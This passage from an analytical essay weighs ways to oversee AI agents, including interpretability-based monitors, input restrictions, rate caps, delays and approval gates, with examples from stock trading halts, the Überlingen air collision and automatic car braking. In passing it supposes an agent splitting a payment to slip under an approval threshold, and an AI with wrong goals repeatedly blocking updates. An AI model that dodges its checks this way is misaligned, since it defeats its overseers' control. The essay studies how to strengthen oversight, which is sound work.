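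The overseer also couldn't realistically read everything the tool produces. It can describe every token, and a typical Claude Code response of 2,400 words has roughly 3,000 tokens. At 100 words each, the descriptions would take more than 20 hours to read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. In practice, the overseer would again depend on an AI to decide what deserves her attention.

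Another tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a shorter reading that lists concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are more useful for suggesting where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English, and the tool's descriptions showed a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with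 untranslated replies. They could then read those examples themselves instead of relying on the tool's descriptions.

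## Narrowing or slowing the AI to match the human

Better displays, debates and interpretability tools leave the AI as it is and try to improve what its overseer knows. An organisation can also change the AI. It can give the AI less information, cap how fast it acts, delay its actions, or make it wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. These measures address different problems:

| Measure | Access gap | Uptake gap | Intervention window |
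|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict inputs | Smaller, because the AI knows less | May leave less to review | Unchanged, or shorter if the AI detects hazards later |
| Limit the rate of action | No effect | Smaller, if the overseer can keep up with the limit | Longer for harm that builds up over many actions |
| Delay each action | No effect | Smaller, if she uses the extra time | Longer by the length of the delay |
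| Require approval for irreversible actions | No effect, unless the request shows the evidence | More time, but also requests to read | Open until she answers |

### Taking information away

Restricting an AI's inputs narrows the gap between what it and its overseer can observe, but gives the overseer no new information. Suppose a plant controller reads a leak detector that the operator can't see. If an engineer disconnects the detector, both the controller and the operator will learn about a leak only when water reaches the corridor. If the water takes 20 minutes to get there and nobody can prevent serious damage after 25, disconnecting the detector cuts the time to intervene from 25 minutes to 5. The camera view that DeepMind gave AlphaStar made its games against humans fairer, but a plant operator doesn't need to compete with the controller on equal terms.

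Restrictions make more sense for information the AI doesn't need. A coding agent can repair a login page without seeing the payroll records, and it can't leak records it never sees, so the overseer has one less thing to watch for. Withholding information the AI does need is riskier, and in some of the off-switch games it makes the AI defer less.

### Capping the number of actions

Suppose an agent makes ten changes a minute and its overseer can review two. She falls behind by eight changes a minute, or 240 in half an hour. Capping the agent at two changes a minute lets her keep up, but a one-hour job then takes five hours.

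The cap also has to cover short periods. AlphaStar could act in bursts within its limit, and an agent limited to 120 actions an hour could take them all in the first minute. Counting actions may not be enough, because a single command can delete a thousand files. A limit on files deleted or money moved would track the possible harm more closely.

### A delay on the wrong screen

A delay gives the overseer more time, but she may spend it looking at something else. Suppose she supervises 20 agents and opens one agent's page at a time for 15 seconds, so she returns to each page every five minutes. Before an irreversible action, an agent waits *D* seconds and shows the action on its own page. She sees only what is pending when she opens the page, and needs 10 seconds to understand an action and cancel it. Her chance of stopping a harmful action is then

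*P* = (*D* − 10) / 300, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

| Delay | She checks all 20 agents in turn | She never checks this agent | An alert brings her to the page within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 s | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 s | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| 310 s | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With an alert, a delay of 15 seconds is enough. Without one, the delay must be longer than five minutes for her to be sure of seeing the action in time, and no delay helps if she never checks the agent. The table assumes that she recognises every harmful action and never gets two alerts at once. The one-second braking delay in Tempe came without an alert, so it reduced the car's braking time without helping the operator.

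Delays also add up. An agent that takes 40 irreversible actions an hour and waits 30 seconds before each one is idle for 20 minutes of that hour.

### Pausing a stock market

Stock and futures exchanges have long used automatic pauses. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how a large automated program rapidly sold E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index.

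At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. According to IFM (2011), the pause came exactly when the contract reached its low for the day. Prices then steadied and began to rise, even though the selling program kept going for more than five minutes (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

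CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that the market needed. It also pointed out that shares, which had no such pause, continued to drop after the futures had stopped falling. But the company has an interest in this conclusion, and prices might have recovered without the pause. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by letting orders build up, many of them placed by other programs.

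US exchanges now also pause trading in individual shares. Most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that averaged $25.00 has limits of $23.75 and $26.25. If the best available price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 occasions when a share reached a limit and 10,763 five-minute pauses, or about one pause for every nine, so most of the problems cleared up within 15 seconds. An AI system could use the same design, holding a questionable action for a few seconds and calling a person only if the problem persists.

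There is fairly good evidence that trading halts make prices more stable. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied 8,896 halts on European exchanges in 2016. Prices fluctuated significantly less after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive.

In March 2020, sharp falls in share prices triggered four 15-minute trading halts across all US stock exchanges. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' trade body published, reports that selling pressure eased and traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell.

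A badly designed trading halt may worsen a sell-off. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first trading day. Three days later, the markets closed half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Studies of other markets differ on how common such rushes are.

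An AI agent that knows its limits might also change its behaviour to get around them. For example, if payments above $1,000 require approval, it could split a payment of $5,000 into six smaller ones.

### Time that people don't use

Confirmation steps in AI agents give people much more time than a trading halt, because the agent waits for the user to answer. Even so, most testers in Anthropic's study approved the planted dangerous command. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would mean fewer requests and probably less fatigue, but most testers approved the command even early in a session.

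The testers had no time limit, so a longer pause probably wouldn't have helped much. A request that explained the command's effect in plain words might have helped more. Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the same commands, which suggests that an organisation should use the pause to run such checks as well as to ask a person.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Slowing an AI to human speed can be dangerous when the human has a worse view and only seconds to act. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The two systems coordinate their first commands so one crew climbs and the other descends.

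One controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, he was working at two screens with different scales while also guiding a delayed Airbus towards landing. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a backup mode without a visual collision warning, and he didn't know the warning was missing. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times, but couldn't get through.

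| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then reports the Boeing ahead to the right when it is ahead to the left |
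| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

A simulation by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, showed that the planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The controller's radar picture refreshed only about three times between the first TCAS commands and the collision. BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had noticed that both planes were descending.

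The collision doesn't prove that the automatic system should always override the controller. BFU also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either instruction would have worked alone, but both aircraft descended because the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had a reason to obey the controller, since their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and the international rules were unclear. The controller also lacked access to TCAS's commands, because the system didn't send them to the ground.

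The controller could have been an effective overseer with more time. The missing visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and BFU concluded that he could then have separated the planes with an immediate instruction. TCAS would not have needed to intervene.

Restricting TCAS to the controller's 12-second radar picture would have made its commands worse without settling whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. BFU instead recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so is too dangerous, and that aircraft automatically send TCAS commands to controllers. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS takes priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports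 that Eurocontrol makes an exception for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

### Braking without waiting for the driver

Crash statistics provide evidence that fast automatic systems in cars prevent harm. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, compared crash rates for cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars without a system. For cars that could also brake automatically, the reduction was 50%. The two groups included different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a system loses much of its benefit when it has to wait for the driver.

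The Volvo in Tempe came with automatic braking from the factory, but it was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17.

Sometimes a person can't respond at all. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and takes control if a crash is imminent. In 2016, it pulled a jet out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot passed out. The jet would have crashed if the system had needed the pilot's approval.

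Narrow inputs can also make an automatic system more dangerous. According to US regulators, the selling program in the flash crash set its pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price. When panic increased the volume, the program sold faster. A program that also monitored the price could have slowed down or stopped.

These examples are a strong argument against restricting the inputs of safety systems, but they don't show that a general AI agent can safely act on everything it observes. An automatic brake has a simple purpose and few possible actions, and engineers can test it thousands of times. A coding agent with access to all of a company's files could use them in ways that nobody has tested.

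### Free to stop, but not to act

An organisation can let an AI use everything it observes to warn people, stop or retreat, but require approval before it does anything else. Automatic trading halts already work this way, because the software monitors prices across the market but can only hold or pause trading. This keeps much of the safety benefit of wider observation while limiting how the AI can act on it.

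Letting an AI hold back an action on its own, but requiring approval before it takes a different one, works well when doing nothing is nearly harmless. Suppose a payment agent reads a supplier's entire history and notices that the bank details on a new invoice have changed. It can hold the payment without asking anyone, but it needs approval to pay a different account. If the hold was a mistake, the supplier gets paid a day late.

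But permission to stop still gives an AI power. An AI with the wrong goals could keep blocking a security update, and an attacker could feed false readings to a plant's controller to trigger a shutdown. People therefore need to be able to see why the AI stopped and to restart the work where that is safe. Users may also switch the feature off if the AI stops too often, as many Claude Code users have done with permission requests.

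### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, works because aviation authorities approved a small set of emergency manoeuvres in advance. It tells the crew to climb or descend, then announces when the conflict is over so that the pilots can return to the controller's instructions.

Software can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and notices a possible error halfway through. If it stops, some customers may be in both databases and be charged twice. It could retreat safely by restoring the old database, but only if someone has kept a copy and tested the procedure. The overseer should therefore approve the retreat before the work begins, while she has time to think.

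Halting a market can also hurt people who urgently need to sell. Draus and Van Achter, whose work Guillaumie and colleagues review, argue that halts are more useful when few traders are likely to be in that position.

A simple rule shows how much this matters. If an AI believes that continuing will cause harm *H* with probability *p*, and stopping causes harm *S*, it should stop when

*p* > *S* / *H*

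A warehouse robot might block an aisle by stopping, which is perhaps a thousandth as bad as dropping a load on someone. It should therefore stop if the chance of such an accident exceeds 0.1%. For a driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway, stopping might be half as bad as the collision it is meant to prevent, so the car should stop only if the chance of that collision exceeds 50%. Below that, it would do better to slow down or move to the shoulder. Giving both machines the same threshold would make at least one of them dangerous.

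These estimates depend on the AI's judgement of the situation, which the overseer may have no time to check. Designers can still limit the damage from a wrong estimate by deciding in advance which kinds of stop or retreat the AI may use at each stage of a task.

### When narrowing is worth its cost

Narrowing or slowing an AI is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* × Δ*s* > *C*

where *q* is the probability that an action is harmful, *H* is the harm that nobody can undo afterwards, Δ*s* is the increase in the overseer's chance of stopping it, and *C* is the cost of the measure per action. That cost includes any accidents that happen because the AI sees less or reacts later.

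Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and loses $50,000, and holding payments overnight raises the chance of catching a fraud from 20% to 80%. The hold saves an average of

0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.60 = $3 per payment

If the hold costs 50 cents per payment, it is clearly worthwhile. But if the bank can recover 90% of stolen money, the hold saves only 30 cents per payment, which is less than it costs. Reversible actions therefore rarely justify a long delay, unless the harm is likely to go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse.

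How much time people have to intervene also matters. An overnight hold gives an accountant time to phone the supplier, but when a car is a second from a collision, any delay long enough to consult the driver would cause the crash. When there is so little time, people have to oversee the system beforehand, by testing it and limiting what it may do.

An organisation should also ask how much of the AI's benefit depends on its extra information. A login-repair agent can work almost as well without payroll records, but TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is useless without the other aircraft's position. If the AI needs the information and the action can wait, it is usually better to slow the action than to restrict what the AI can see. A coding agent that has to read thirty files to find out what a change might break should read them all, then wait for approval before it releases the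 change to customers.
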